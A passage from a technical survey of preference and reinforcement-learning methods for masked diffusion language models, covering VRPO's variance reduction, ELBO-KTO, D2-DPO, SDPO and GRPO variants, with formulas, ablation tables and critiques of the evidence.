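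*GDSD* (2026) disputes that the gap is negligible, arguing that the gap and the estimation error can badly distort likelihood ratios in reinforcement learning. It cites work linking such distortions to training collapse. DPO is less sensitive to these errors because it uses the logarithm of the ratio. An error of 1 in a log-likelihood difference shifts the DPO score by 0.2 but multiplies an importance ratio by 2.7. But Zhu and colleagues do not measure how the gaps change during training, so the claim that the gaps cancel rests on the models' similarity and the benchmark results.

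### More masks, spread over masking levels

VRPO reduces noise in three ways, none of which biases the score. The most direct is to average over more masks. With $n$ independent draws, the variance of an ELBO estimate is proportional to $1/n$, and the computation is proportional to $n$. Zhu and colleagues use $n=8$ for LLaDA 1.5.

VRPO also spends those masks efficiently. Suppose the estimator draws $n_t$ masking levels, which Zhu and colleagues call timesteps, and $n_y$ masks at each. Its variance is then

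$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mathcal B})=\frac{V_{\mathrm{level}}}{n_t}+\frac{V_{\mathrm{tokens}}}{n_t\,n_y}.$$

$V_{\mathrm{level}}$ is the variance due to the amount of masking, and $V_{\mathrm{tokens}}$ is the average variance due to the choice of tokens. With the total $n=n_t n_y$ fixed, only the term with $V_{\mathrm{level}}$ depends on how the masks are divided among levels, and it is smallest when every mask has its own level. Eight masks at eight different levels therefore give a lower-variance estimate than eight masks at one level, with the same amount of compute.

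This helps more when $V_{\mathrm{level}}$ is larger. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) measured the two sources separately and found that the random level accounts for most of the ELBO's variance. In the VRPO measurements with four shared masks, the score's variance was 7.3 when all four had the same level and 2.2 when each had its own. Putting these values into the formula gives 6.8 for the level and 2.0 for the tokens, so here too the level dominates, at about three quarters of the total.

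Zhu and colleagues also measured the score's variance at fixed masking rates. It was between 0.62 and 0.72 at rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and 1.26 at 0.8. They conclude that no single masking rate causes most of the noise. They did not study schedules that adapt the rates during training.

### Shared masks

The largest reduction in variance comes from giving the trained model and the reference model the same masked copies of a response. The score uses only the difference between their ELBOs, so when an unusually hard mask lowers both estimates, the effect largely cancels out. At the start of training the two models are identical, so shared masks give a score of exactly zero, while separate masks give a random score.

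If $V_\theta$ and $V_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the variances of the two models' ELBO estimates and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the score's variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)=\beta^2\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\Big[V_\theta(y)+V_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-2\rho(y)\sqrt{V_\theta(y)\,V_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

With $\beta=0.2$ and a variance of 100 for each of the four estimates, the score has a variance of $0.04\times400=16$, or a standard deviation of 4, if the estimates are independent. If shared masks produce a correlation of 0.999, the variance falls to 0.016 and the standard deviation to about 0.13. Sharing masks requires no additional passes through the network.

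The benefit depends on the correlation staying high as the trained model moves away from its starting point. Zhu and colleagues ran both models on 128 examples with the same masks and report a correlation of 0.999985 after 20 steps, 0.999848 after 100 steps and 0.999152 at the end. By their description, though, they correlated ELBO estimates across different examples, while the formula uses the correlation across random masks for a single answer. Both models will give a low ELBO to answers that are much longer or harder than others, so the correlation across examples would be high even with separate masks.

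The variance measurements provide a better check. With four masks per estimate, sharing reduced the score's variance from 2,183.7 to 2.2. If the two models' estimates are equally noisy, this implies a correlation of about 0.999 for a typical answer. The reported figure therefore seems about right, although the method used to obtain it doesn't establish it.

Zhu and colleagues call this technique antithetic sampling, while *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the usual statistical term, common random numbers. Antithetic sampling normally means pairing draws whose errors have opposite signs, so that they cancel in a sum, whereas common random numbers give the errors the same sign, so that they cancel in a difference. Bie and colleagues use something closer to the usual antithetic method when they fine-tune LLaDA2.0 on a masked text together with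 a second copy that hides exactly the tokens visible in the first.

VRPO draws separate masks for the chosen and the rejected response. Jeon and colleagues couple the masks of two sequences under the same model and find that this reduces the variance of their likelihood ratio. In principle, DPO could couple masks across both models and responses, but responses of different lengths would need a rule for matching their masks.

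### How the noise reaches the gradient

Training uses the gradient of the loss, and shared masks help it less than they help the score. For one pair, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\hat s)=-\,\sigma(-\hat s)\,\nabla_\theta\hat s,\qquad \nabla_\theta\hat s=\beta\big[\nabla_\theta\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y_l)\big].$$

The reference model drops out of $\nabla_\theta\hat s$ because its weights are fixed, so sharing masks with it reduces the noise only in the weight $\sigma(-\hat s)$, which scales each pair's gradient. Drawing more masks and spreading them over different masking levels reduce the noise in both $\sigma(-\hat s)$ and $\nabla_\theta\hat s$.

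The weight always lies between 0 and 1, which limits the effect of noise in the score on the gradient, but extreme noise can still make the weight nearly meaningless. Consider a pair that the model already ranks correctly, with a true score of 2, so its weight should be 0.12. Assuming normally distributed noise, a score variance of 2.2 raises the average weight to about 0.19. At a variance of 2,183.7, the weight is almost always close to 0 or 1 and averages 0.48. The model then trains about as strongly on pairs it has already learned as on pairs it gets wrong.

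The loss curves show the same problem. Without shared masks, Zhu and colleagues' training losses are in the tens, although a model that had learned nothing would have a loss of 0.69 if the likelihoods were exact. With shared masks, the losses are between roughly 0.4 and 1.

### The ablation

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA with six sampling configurations and measured the variances for each, repeating the calculation eight times for every preference pair. To save memory, they recorded the gradient of only one layer in the first transformer block. The table shows these variances and the results on four of the nine benchmarks: GSM8K for math, HumanEval for code, IFEval for following precise instructions, and Arena-Hard for open-ended requests, where GPT-4 judges the answers.

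| Levels × masks per level | Shared masks | Score variance | Loss variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 0.087 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 0.0031 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 0.0026 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 0.032 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
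| 2 × 2 | yes | 4.7 | 0.0073 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2,183.7 | 62.0 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

Increasing the number of masks from one to eight improves all four benchmarks, and most of the gain on GSM8K and IFEval comes from the increase to four. From four masks to eight, the variance falls about as much as the $1/n$ rule predicts. From one mask to four, it falls from 44.0 to 2.2, a factor of 20, while the rule predicts a factor of four. A few extreme draws could explain the high variance with a single mask, since eight repetitions per pair is a small number for such noisy estimates.

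Some of the benchmark differences are too small to interpret. Zhu and colleagues repeated the eight-mask run with two more random seeds, and the standard deviation across the three runs was 0.6 points on GSM8K, 0.7 on HumanEval and 0.9 on IFEval. On GSM8K, using eight masks instead of four improved the score by 0.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation, while using eight instead of one improved it by 3.2 points, which is well above it.

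The run without shared masks is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. Its score variance is about 50 times that of the single-mask run, yet it does better on all of the nine benchmarks except HumanEval and has the best Arena-Hard result of all six configurations. This is less surprising given its gradient variance, which is 10.6, slightly below the single-mask run's 13.0, because each response still has four masks to average over. So the score's variance, on which VRPO's main analysis rests, predicts training results poorly when the configurations differ in whether they share masks. The gradient's variance is a better predictor, though it doesn't explain the Arena-Hard result either.

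Zhu and colleagues say that benchmark scores depend on generalization as well as optimization, and that VRPO was designed to improve optimization. They suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more diverse data patterns. But the trained model learns from four masks per response whether or not the reference model uses the same ones, so separate masks don't add variety. They do make the weight on each pair noisier, so training keeps updating the model on pairs it already ranks correctly. This might improve the style of open-ended answers and hurt performance on code. One could test this by using shared masks with a lower $\beta$ or longer training. The 1.7-point advantage on Arena-Hard could also be chance, since Zhu and colleagues left that benchmark out of their repeated runs to avoid variation from the judge.

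The preprint reports that VRPO brings limited benefits on Arena-Hard and MTBench, both of which use an AI judge. The ACL version drops that remark and gives another possible cause of unstable training, a mismatch between human preference data and the way a diffusion model learns to restore masked text.

### Training recipe and cost

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA 1.5 for one epoch on the preference pairs, with $\beta=0.2$ and a frozen copy of LLaDA 8B Instruct as the reference model. They added a supervised fine-tuning loss with a weight of 0.05 to stabilize training. The batch size was 64, and the learning rate rose to $5\times10^{-7}$ over 15 steps and then followed a cosine decay. To use the hardware efficiently, they packed several examples into each 4,096-token sequence and blocked attention between examples. They filled the remaining space with end-of-sequence tokens but, unlike in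 LLaDA's supervised fine-tuning, left these out of the loss.

The run took about 405 H100 GPU-hours. Using eight masks takes roughly eight times as much compute as using one, so a single-mask run would take around 50 GPU-hours. Zhu and colleagues put the total at less than 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining. They did no hyperparameter search because they lacked the hardware, so better settings may exist for VRPO and for the configurations it was compared with.

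The ablation also doesn't show whether eight masks per pair are the best use of that computation. The eight-mask run processes eight times as many masked copies as the single-mask run, but Zhu and colleagues don't compare it with a single-mask run on eight times as many pairs. New pairs would reduce the noise from both the data and the masks. They wouldn't reduce the bias, but with shared masks it may be small enough to accept.

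Later work varies in how many masks it uses per estimate. *DIFFA-2* (2026) applies VRPO to a diffusion model that answers questions about audio, with four masks per estimate and the same masks for the policy and reference models. Bie and colleagues trained LLaDA2.0 at up to 100 billion parameters with DPO on 1.5 million pairs, using $\beta=0.1$ and one mask draw per ELBO estimate. They don't mention sharing that draw with the reference model. They report no comparison with more masks, so their results show that single-mask DPO is usable at that scale but not how much accuracy it loses.

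In *AR-MAP*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call VRPO's computational overhead prohibitive, which seems too strong for a run of 405 GPU hours. The extra masks also affect only training, so the finished model generates text as fast as before. In the paper's own runs on another diffusion model, SDAR-8B, VRPO averaged 70.3 over six benchmarks, compared with 66.7 for plain DPO.

Zhu and colleagues expect the same techniques to help PPO and GRPO, but they tested only DPO. In the preprint, they applied the idea to the KL penalty, which, like the DPO score, uses a difference of ELBOs. In the ACL version, they extend it to importance ratios and say that this introduces no bias. This is true for the logarithm of the ratio, but exponentiating the estimate to get the ratio itself introduces bias. Shared masks would reduce this bias but not remove it.

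## Other objectives that learn from stored preferences

VRPO keeps the form of DPO's objective and improves its likelihood estimates. Other methods that train on a fixed dataset also change the form of the objective. ELBO-KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, and stepwise decomposition can rank several responses at once. For masked text, though, these methods measure a response in much the same way, by the difference between the trained model's ELBO and the reference model's.

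### Learning from single responses

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. Everyday feedback is often simpler, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), first built for autoregressive models, can learn from this simpler feedback. Jindal, Sang and colleagues adapt KTO to masked diffusion models as ELBO-KTO in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*.

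KTO starts from the log-ratio $r=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ and compares it with a reference point $z_0$. The loss for one response is

$$\ell=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big] & \text{if the response is good,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big] & \text{if it is bad.}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can correct for an imbalance between good and bad responses in the dataset. The reference point is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model for that prompt, which equals the average of $r$ over the answers the trained model would write. The loss on a good response is therefore lowest when its log-ratio $r$ is well above that average.

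A masked diffusion model can compute neither $r$ nor $z_0$ exactly. Jindal and colleagues replace $r$ with the ELBO margin,

$$\hat r=\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y\mid x)-\hat{\mathcal B}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

DPO's preference score is $\beta$ times the difference between two such margins, so VRPO's ways of reducing noise apply here too, including shared masks. The KL term is harder to replace. Estimating it would mean generating fresh answers for every prompt and then estimating their ELBOs. Jindal and colleagues instead use the average margin of the $m$ responses in the current batch,

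$$\hat b=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat r_j,$$

which needs no further passes through the network. They treat $\hat b$ as a constant when computing the gradient.

The KL divergence is an average over the model's own answers and is never negative, while the batch mean is taken over stored answers and can have either sign. Using the batch mean also makes ELBO-KTO compare responses, as DPO does, although these responses can answer different prompts. Suppose a batch contains one good response with margin $r_w$ and one bad response with margin $r_l$. Each margin is half the difference away from their mean, so with both weights equal to 1 the loss is $1-\sigma(\beta(r_w-r_l)/2)$. For the same two margins, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta(r_w-r_l))$.

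### Why the batch mean helps

Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B Instruct with and without the batch mean on kto-mix-14k, which has about 13,500 labelled training responses. They measured the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's output to the original model's.

| β | Learning rate | No baseline | Batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.5 | 64.8 |
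| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.4 | 64.7 |

The batch mean adds between 5.3 and 9.3 points. It also reduces how much results vary across settings, from about 5 points to about 1.

The paper proves that, among baselines that use a single value for the whole batch, the batch mean minimizes the variance that random masking adds to the centred margins. This explains little of the gain, because with eight responses per batch and independent masks for each, the batch mean removes only one eighth of that variance compared with no baseline.

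A better explanation, which Jindal and colleagues also give, is that centring keeps the loss from saturating. The logistic function is nearly flat at both ends. With $\beta=0.1$, a good response with a margin of −50 gives the function an input of −5, where its slope is about 0.007, compared with 0.25 at zero. The response therefore hardly affects the gradient, although the model has most to learn from it. DPO avoids this problem because its loss is steepest for pairs the model ranks badly wrong. If training lowers the margins of good and bad responses together, subtracting their mean moves them back towards the steep part of the curve.

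Centring also reduces how much noise raises the average loss. The logistic function is symmetric around zero, so symmetric noise in a margin close to the batch mean leaves the average loss unchanged. In DPO, the same noise raises the average loss even when the score is zero.

The ablation compares using the batch mean as the reference point with using none. It doesn't test the batch mean against an estimate of the KL divergence, such as the one in the original KTO, which uses mismatched prompts and responses.

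### Results and cost of ELBO-KTO

In their main experiments, Jindal and colleagues train LLaDA 8B Instruct for one epoch on each of two datasets, drawing eight masks per response for kto-mix-14k and four for UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback, a set of AI-scored responses, has 61,100 training pairs. They split these into single responses, marking the chosen ones good and the rejected ones bad.

GPT-4o mini then compares each new answer with one from the original model, in both orders. A model wins only if GPT-4o mini picks its answer both times. Any other result is a tie, which counts as half a win. The table gives these adjusted win rates in percent, along with those of LLaDA 1.5 and of the responses already in the datasets.

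| Compared with LLaDA 8B Instruct | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| Chosen responses in the dataset | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| Rejected responses in the dataset | 47.3 | 40.0 |

The gain over the original model is clear on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, the 90% confidence interval for ELBO-KTO is 60.9% to 63.7%, so the trained model roughly matches the dataset's chosen responses. ELBO-KTO's two-point lead over LLaDA 1.5 is less certain, because the figure for LLaDA 1.5 also has sampling error.

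The 8.7-point lead on kto-mix-14k is too large to be explained by sampling, but it provides little evidence about the objectives because the training data also differed. LLaDA 1.5 learned from a larger set of pairs drawn from a different distribution, while ELBO-KTO was trained on the training portion of each dataset and tested on the rest. Jindal and colleagues say that the comparison isn't like for like, but they also take it as a sign that well-targeted data can be more sample-efficient than a larger mixture. That may be true, but separating the effect of the data from that of the loss would require a VRPO run on the same responses.

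The evaluation also relies entirely on model judges. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge, the win rates are 63.8% and 62.2%. The two judges agree moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.56 on kto-mix-14k and 0.61 on UltraFeedback, but both come from OpenAI and might be biased toward the same style of answer. Jindal and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work.

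Tests with fixed answers avoid that problem, and on these the model trained on UltraFeedback improved clearly in maths and changed little elsewhere. Its score on the maths test GSM8K rose from 79.5% to 82.8%, a gain several times the run-to-run variation that Zhu and colleagues found for VRPO. MMLU and the science test GPQA rose by less than a point each, HumanEval stayed at 42.7%, and the commonsense test HellaSwag fell from 78.0% to 77.3%.

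In another experiment on kto-mix-14k, Jindal and colleagues removed some of the good responses or some of the bad ones and adjusted the weights to compensate. Removing good responses hurt much more than removing bad ones. This fits the earlier finding that the ELBO is better suited to raising a likelihood than to lowering one. But KTO shows the same pattern in autoregressive models, whose likelihoods are exact, so the ELBO may not be the cause.

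The reference model never changes, so Jindal and colleagues computed its ELBOs on kto-mix-14k once and stored the masks for the trained model to reuse. This took 37 minutes on eight H100s, and training took another 172, for a total of about 28 GPU-hours, a small fraction of what LLaDA 1.5 needed for its much larger dataset. They also count half as many passes per example as DPO. This saves memory, but it doesn't save computation when the data are pairs, because splitting each pair doubles the number of examples.

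### The substitution in image models

Researchers first put an ELBO into DPO for image generators. An image diffusion model begins with random noise and removes it over many steps, so its likelihood is also hard to compute. Wallace and colleagues published Diffusion-DPO for such models in 2024. *ColorFLUX* (2026), a paper on colouring old photographs, describes how it replaces log-likelihoods with ELBO terms, which for images come down to squared errors. Training adds noise to an image, and the network guesses what was added. If $e_\theta$ and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the two models' squared errors, the loss is

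$$-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\big(e_\theta(x_w)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w)\big)-\big(e_\theta(x_l)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l)\big)\Big]\right)\right].$$

The loss falls when the trained model restores the chosen image better than the reference model does, or restores the rejected image worse. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound on the loss over whole denoising trajectories, which training can estimate one step at a time. Diffusion-DPO already used the idea behind shared masks, since it gives both models the same noised image. KTO was also applied to image models before text diffusion, in a method called Diffusion-KTO.

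### DPO on a Markov chain

In *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models*, Borso, Paglieri and colleagues (2025) adapted the derivation to discrete data two months before LLaDA 1.5 appeared. They describe generation as a continuous-time Markov chain, a process that stays in one state until it jumps to another at a random time. Here a state is a partly masked text, and a jump fills in a token. Their method, D2-DPO, compares the trained model's jump rates with those of the reference model.

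The derivation follows Diffusion-DPO. It begins with the objective behind DPO, reward minus a KL penalty, and replaces the KL divergence between finished answers with the divergence between whole unmasking paths, which is at least as large. Sampling the paths by which the trained model would have reached a stored answer is intractable, so Borso and colleagues mask the stored answer at random. They then use Jensen's inequality to move the average over masks outside the function $-\log\sigma$.

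For a general Markov chain, the result includes the difference between the two models' total jump rates. With masking this difference vanishes, because each model's token probabilities add up to one and both leave a mask at the same total rate. What remains, with $t$ again the masking rate, is

$$\hat\Delta(y_t)=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf 1[y_t^i=\mathrm M]\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y^i\mid y_t,x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^i\mid y_t,x)},$$

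$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\hat\Delta(y_{w,t})-\beta\hat\Delta(y_{l,t})\big)\Big].$$

$\hat\Delta$ is the difference between two ELBO estimates, each from one mask that both models share. So for masked text, D2-DPO is DPO with a single shared mask per response and the same masking rate for the chosen and rejected responses. The theory of jump rates gives a new justification for this estimate but doesn't make it less noisy. Zhu and colleagues found a single shared mask far noisier than eight, even with the steadier $L/l$ weighting. The step with Jensen's inequality also appears in VRPO. Borso and colleagues accept the resulting upper bound on the loss, while Zhu and colleagues treat the gap between the bound and the loss as a bias and try to shrink it.

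Borso and colleagues tested D2-DPO only on a toy problem. They trained a small masked model to write integers as rows of ones followed by zeros, so 3 is 11100 in five bits. They then trained it with D2-DPO on pairs in which the odd number was always preferred. The share of odd numbers in its output rose above 90%. The share of correctly formed rows dipped at first but recovered to slightly above its starting level. The experiment shows that the loss can shift a model's output without ruining its structure, but it offers little evidence about how the method would work on language.

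### Aligning each step separately

Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition*, start from the same path-level objective and split it into one problem for each level of masking. Given a partly masked answer $y_t$, the network predicts all the missing tokens in one pass. Multiplying those predictions gives a probability $\hat p_\theta(y\mid y_t,x)$ for the complete answer, and each subproblem is

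$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\hat p_\theta(\cdot\mid y_t,x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p_\theta(\cdot\mid y_t,x)\,\|\,\hat p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_t,x)\big).$$

The reward applies to a finished answer, so an ordinary reward model works without scoring half-masked text. The likelihood is also exact, but only in a narrow sense, because it is the one-step estimate applied to a partly visible answer and treats the missing tokens as independent of one another.

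Han and colleagues prove that solving every subproblem also solves the path-level problem when the path reward is the sum of separate rewards for each step. With perfect joint predictions and the same $\beta_t$ at every step, this sum would telescope into the original reward plus a constant. The two rewards differ in practice because real models predict tokens independently and Han and colleagues vary $\beta_t$ with the masking rate.

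The network also can't always express the theorem's optimal solution. That solution reweights the reference predictions by the reward, which generally makes the missing tokens depend on one another. In the earlier example of "ten euros" and "five dollars", if the reward strongly penalizes mixed answers such as "ten dollars", the optimal distribution gives each good answer a probability of one half. A network that predicts both words independently can't represent this distribution in a single step.

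For training, Han and colleagues use $N$ responses to each prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$. The loss of their method, stepwise decomposition preference optimization (SDPO), is

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}\,\log\frac{e^{\beta\hat\Delta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\hat\Delta_j}}\right],$$

where $\hat\Delta_i$ is the single-mask difference defined above. One set of fractions turns the rewards into target weights, the other does the same with the model's scores, and training brings the two together. With $N=2$ and all the weight on the chosen response, this becomes exactly the D2-DPO loss. Any advantage over D2-DPO should therefore come from using more responses, from graded rewards or from the training settings, and not from the decomposition itself.

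The protein experiments support this reading. Han and colleagues trained a model to write protein sequences for a given three-dimensional structure and scored the sequences' predicted stability, where higher is better. With two responses per structure, SDPO scored 0.53, about the same as D2-DPO (0.50) and VRPO (0.55). Its score rose to 0.92 with ten responses and 1.12 with 25, but 100 brought no further improvement. The main protein result is higher, at 1.40, possibly because it used a variant in which the current model writes new sequences and a reward model labels them, so the data are no longer fixed. In a DNA design test, SDPO reached a predicted activity of 6.30, compared with 4.60 for VRPO and 2.97 for D2-DPO.

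For the language experiments, LLaDA 8B Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback. The table includes diffu-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples new answers throughout training. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of GPT-4 Preview, corrected for length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.6 | 78.6 | 52.9 |
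| D2-DPO | 12.1 | 78.1 | 53.8 |
| diffu-GRPO | 12.6 | 80.5 | 53.5 |
| SDPO | 14.2 | 81.2 | 55.1 |

SDPO leads on all three, but the only other method here that learns from stored preferences is D2-DPO, which uses a single mask. VRPO is in the DNA and protein comparisons but not this one, so the table doesn't show whether ranking more responses helps language models more than averaging over more masks. The two methods could also be combined, since the SDPO loss doesn't require $\hat\Delta_i$ to come from one mask.

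*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that turning scores into pairs discards useful information, so it trains image models on groups of scored images instead.

### Preference stages in larger models

LLaDA2.0 is the clearest case of a large diffusion language model with a preference stage. For this stage, Bie and colleagues used 1.5 million preference pairs covering areas including general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference model, and the learning rate starts at its final value from fine-tuning.

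LLaDA2.0's single-mask estimator works on blocks, with the network predicting each block's masked tokens while all earlier blocks are fully visible. A single draw should be less noisy than in LLaDA 8B because most tokens have plenty of text to their left even when the masking rate is close to one, so their log-probabilities should depend less on the rate. Shorter blocks should also tighten the bound, based on measurements by Ivanov and colleagues on small models. Single-mask DPO might therefore suit LLaDA2.0 better than VRPO's results on LLaDA 8B suggest. However, the main benchmark tables compare finished models and give no separate figure for the DPO stage.

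*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes training the next version with continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, again with an ELBO in place of the likelihood. Its description of training mentions no preference pairs. However, it says the training data changed very little from LLaDA2.0, so the earlier 1.5 million pairs may still have influenced the model. inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash* page presents LLaDA2.2 as a model for long tasks with tools. The catalogue LLM Reference, in *LLaDA2.2 Models by InclusionAI* (2026), lists reinforcement learning for this model under the name L-EBPO.

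The field seems to be moving toward training on verifiable rewards. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe this as a newer trend than preference methods such as DPO, and they see preferences as most useful where an explicit reward is hard to define. Work on diffusion language models in 2026 still uses preference pairs, but they tend to appear in recipes that reuse VRPO, such as the one for the audio model DIFFA-2.

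## GRPO with token-by-token substitutes

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards usually means GRPO, whose importance ratio needs the probability of each token given the tokens to its left. The earliest versions for diffusion language models kept the objective and put another number in that slot. Write $\phi_\theta(y_i^k)$ for the log-probability that a method assigns to token $k$ of answer $i$. The ratio becomes

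$$\hat\rho_{i,k}=\exp\big(\phi_\theta(y_i^k)-\phi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i^k)\big),$$

and the rewards, the group advantages, the clipping and the KL penalty work as before. diffu-GRPO, UniGRPO and coupled-GRPO differ mainly in which tokens they hide from the network when they compute $\phi$, while wd1 drops the ratio altogether.

### diffu-GRPO: a blank answer and a partly masked prompt

The cheapest choice for $\phi$ is the one-step estimate. diffu-GRPO is the reinforcement-learning stage of d1, a recipe that Tang, Dolga and colleagues (2025), in *wd1*, call the first reinforcement-learning method for masked diffusion language models. Besides the answer, it masks a random part of the prompt and uses

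$$\phi_\theta(y_i^k)=\log p_\theta(y_i^k\mid x'),$$

where $x'$ is the partly masked prompt. GRPO often makes several updates on each batch of answers, and with a fully visible prompt every one of them would feed the network the same input. diffu-GRPO avoids this by drawing a new prompt mask for each update.

In *MMaDA*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) object to both masks. The model always sees the whole question in real use, so hiding parts of it during training adds randomness without matching any situation the model will face later. And a fully masked answer trains only the first step of generation. In the earlier example of "ten euros" and "five dollars", a reward for "ten euros" makes "ten" and "euros" each more probable from a blank answer. But the objective has no term for the probability of "euros" once "ten" is visible, and a sampler that reveals one token at a time depends on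 that prediction. The same weights make both predictions, so some of the training should carry over.

The original d1 experiments trained LLaDA 8B Instruct first on worked solutions and then with diffu-GRPO. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 82.1% on GSM8K and from 36.2% to 40.2% on MATH500, a set of harder maths problems. It rose from 20.7% to 42.2% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and from 11.7% to 22.1% on Sudoku. Each figure is for the answer length at which the model scored highest.

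Tang and colleagues reran the recipe with and without the worked solutions. With answers of up to 512 tokens, most of the gain on Countdown came from the reinforcement learning, since diffu-GRPO alone raised accuracy from 16.0% to 34.0% and the full recipe reached 35.2%.

### UniGRPO: a partly masked answer

MMaDA is a model for both text and images that starts from the weights of LLaDA 8B Instruct. For its last training stage, Yang and colleagues designed UniGRPO, which leaves the question visible and masks the answer at a random rate $t$. For each masked token it uses

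$$\phi_\theta(y_i^k)=\log p_\theta(y_i^k\mid y_{i,t},x),$$

with $y_{i,t}$ the partly masked answer. Each update needs one pass for the trained model, one for the model that wrote the answers and one for the reference model. All three get the same masked copy, so UniGRPO shares masks in the way VRPO does.

Masking only part of the answer puts each prediction in a more realistic context, but only masked tokens have predictions to score. At a masking rate of 0.1, about nine tenths of the answer therefore contributes nothing to the update. UniGRPO compensates by spreading the masking rates evenly over successive updates on the same batch. For example, with 1,000 noise levels and five updates, a run that starts at level 100 continues at 300, 500, 700 and 900. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on GSM8K, this schedule gave a steadier reward curve and faster convergence than fully random levels.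 They liken it to averaging over several masks, but the weights change between updates, so the schedule doesn't make any single ratio less noisy.

UniGRPO also leaves out the factor $1/t$ that the ELBO puts in front of each masked token. This changes the objective by giving heavily masked copies more weight, but it keeps the ratios closer to 1. If a token's log-probability has risen by 0.1 since sampling, its ratio is 1.11. With the factor $1/t$ inside the exponential and $t=0.1$, the ratio would be 2.72, well outside the usual clipping range.

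An importance ratio should divide one probability by another, but the formula in the MMaDA paper divides their logarithms. If a token's log-probability rises from −2.5 to −2, that quotient is 0.8, as if the token had become less probable. Tang and colleagues write the ratio as the exponential of the difference between the log-probabilities, which gives 1.65.

For maths questions from GSM8K, the reward was 2.0 for a correct answer plus 0.5 for putting the reasoning in the required format. For image generation, the rewards were two automatic scores, one for how well the picture matches the text and one that approximates human preferences. UniGRPO raised accuracy from 65.2% to 73.4% on GSM8K, from 26.5% to 36.0% on MATH500 and from 15.9% to 21.0% on GeoQA, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Both image scores also improved, but training optimized them directly, so the gains are weak evidence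 that the pictures got better in other respects.

The maths gains are large, but they started from a low point. MMaDA was built from a LLaDA model that scores 77% to 78% on GSM8K in Tang and colleagues' tests. Its first training stage, on images and general text, left it at 17.4%, and fine-tuning on long worked solutions raised that to 65.2%. UniGRPO may therefore have been restoring a lost ability, which could be easier than teaching a new one.

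Yang and colleagues tested the masking more fairly by training the same MMaDA checkpoint on GSM8K with d1's masks and with those of their own method, UniGRPO. UniGRPO earned higher rewards throughout training, but they report only training rewards for this comparison.

### Coupled-GRPO: two masks that cover the answer

*DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with the missing tokens directly. Its method, coupled-GRPO, masks part of the answer in one pass and the rest in another. If the first pass hides 60% of the tokens, the second hides the other 40%. Every token therefore gets one score from a partly visible answer.

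Suppose each mask hides two tokens of the four-token answer "return a + b". To isolate the effect of coverage, suppose also that a hidden token's log-probability doesn't depend on which other tokens are visible. The ELBO weight $L/l$ is 2, and averaging over two masks halves it to 1, so a token's log-probability counts once each time a mask hides it.

| Masks | return | a | + | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
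| Coupled: hide "return" and "+", then "a" and "b" | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −3.2 |
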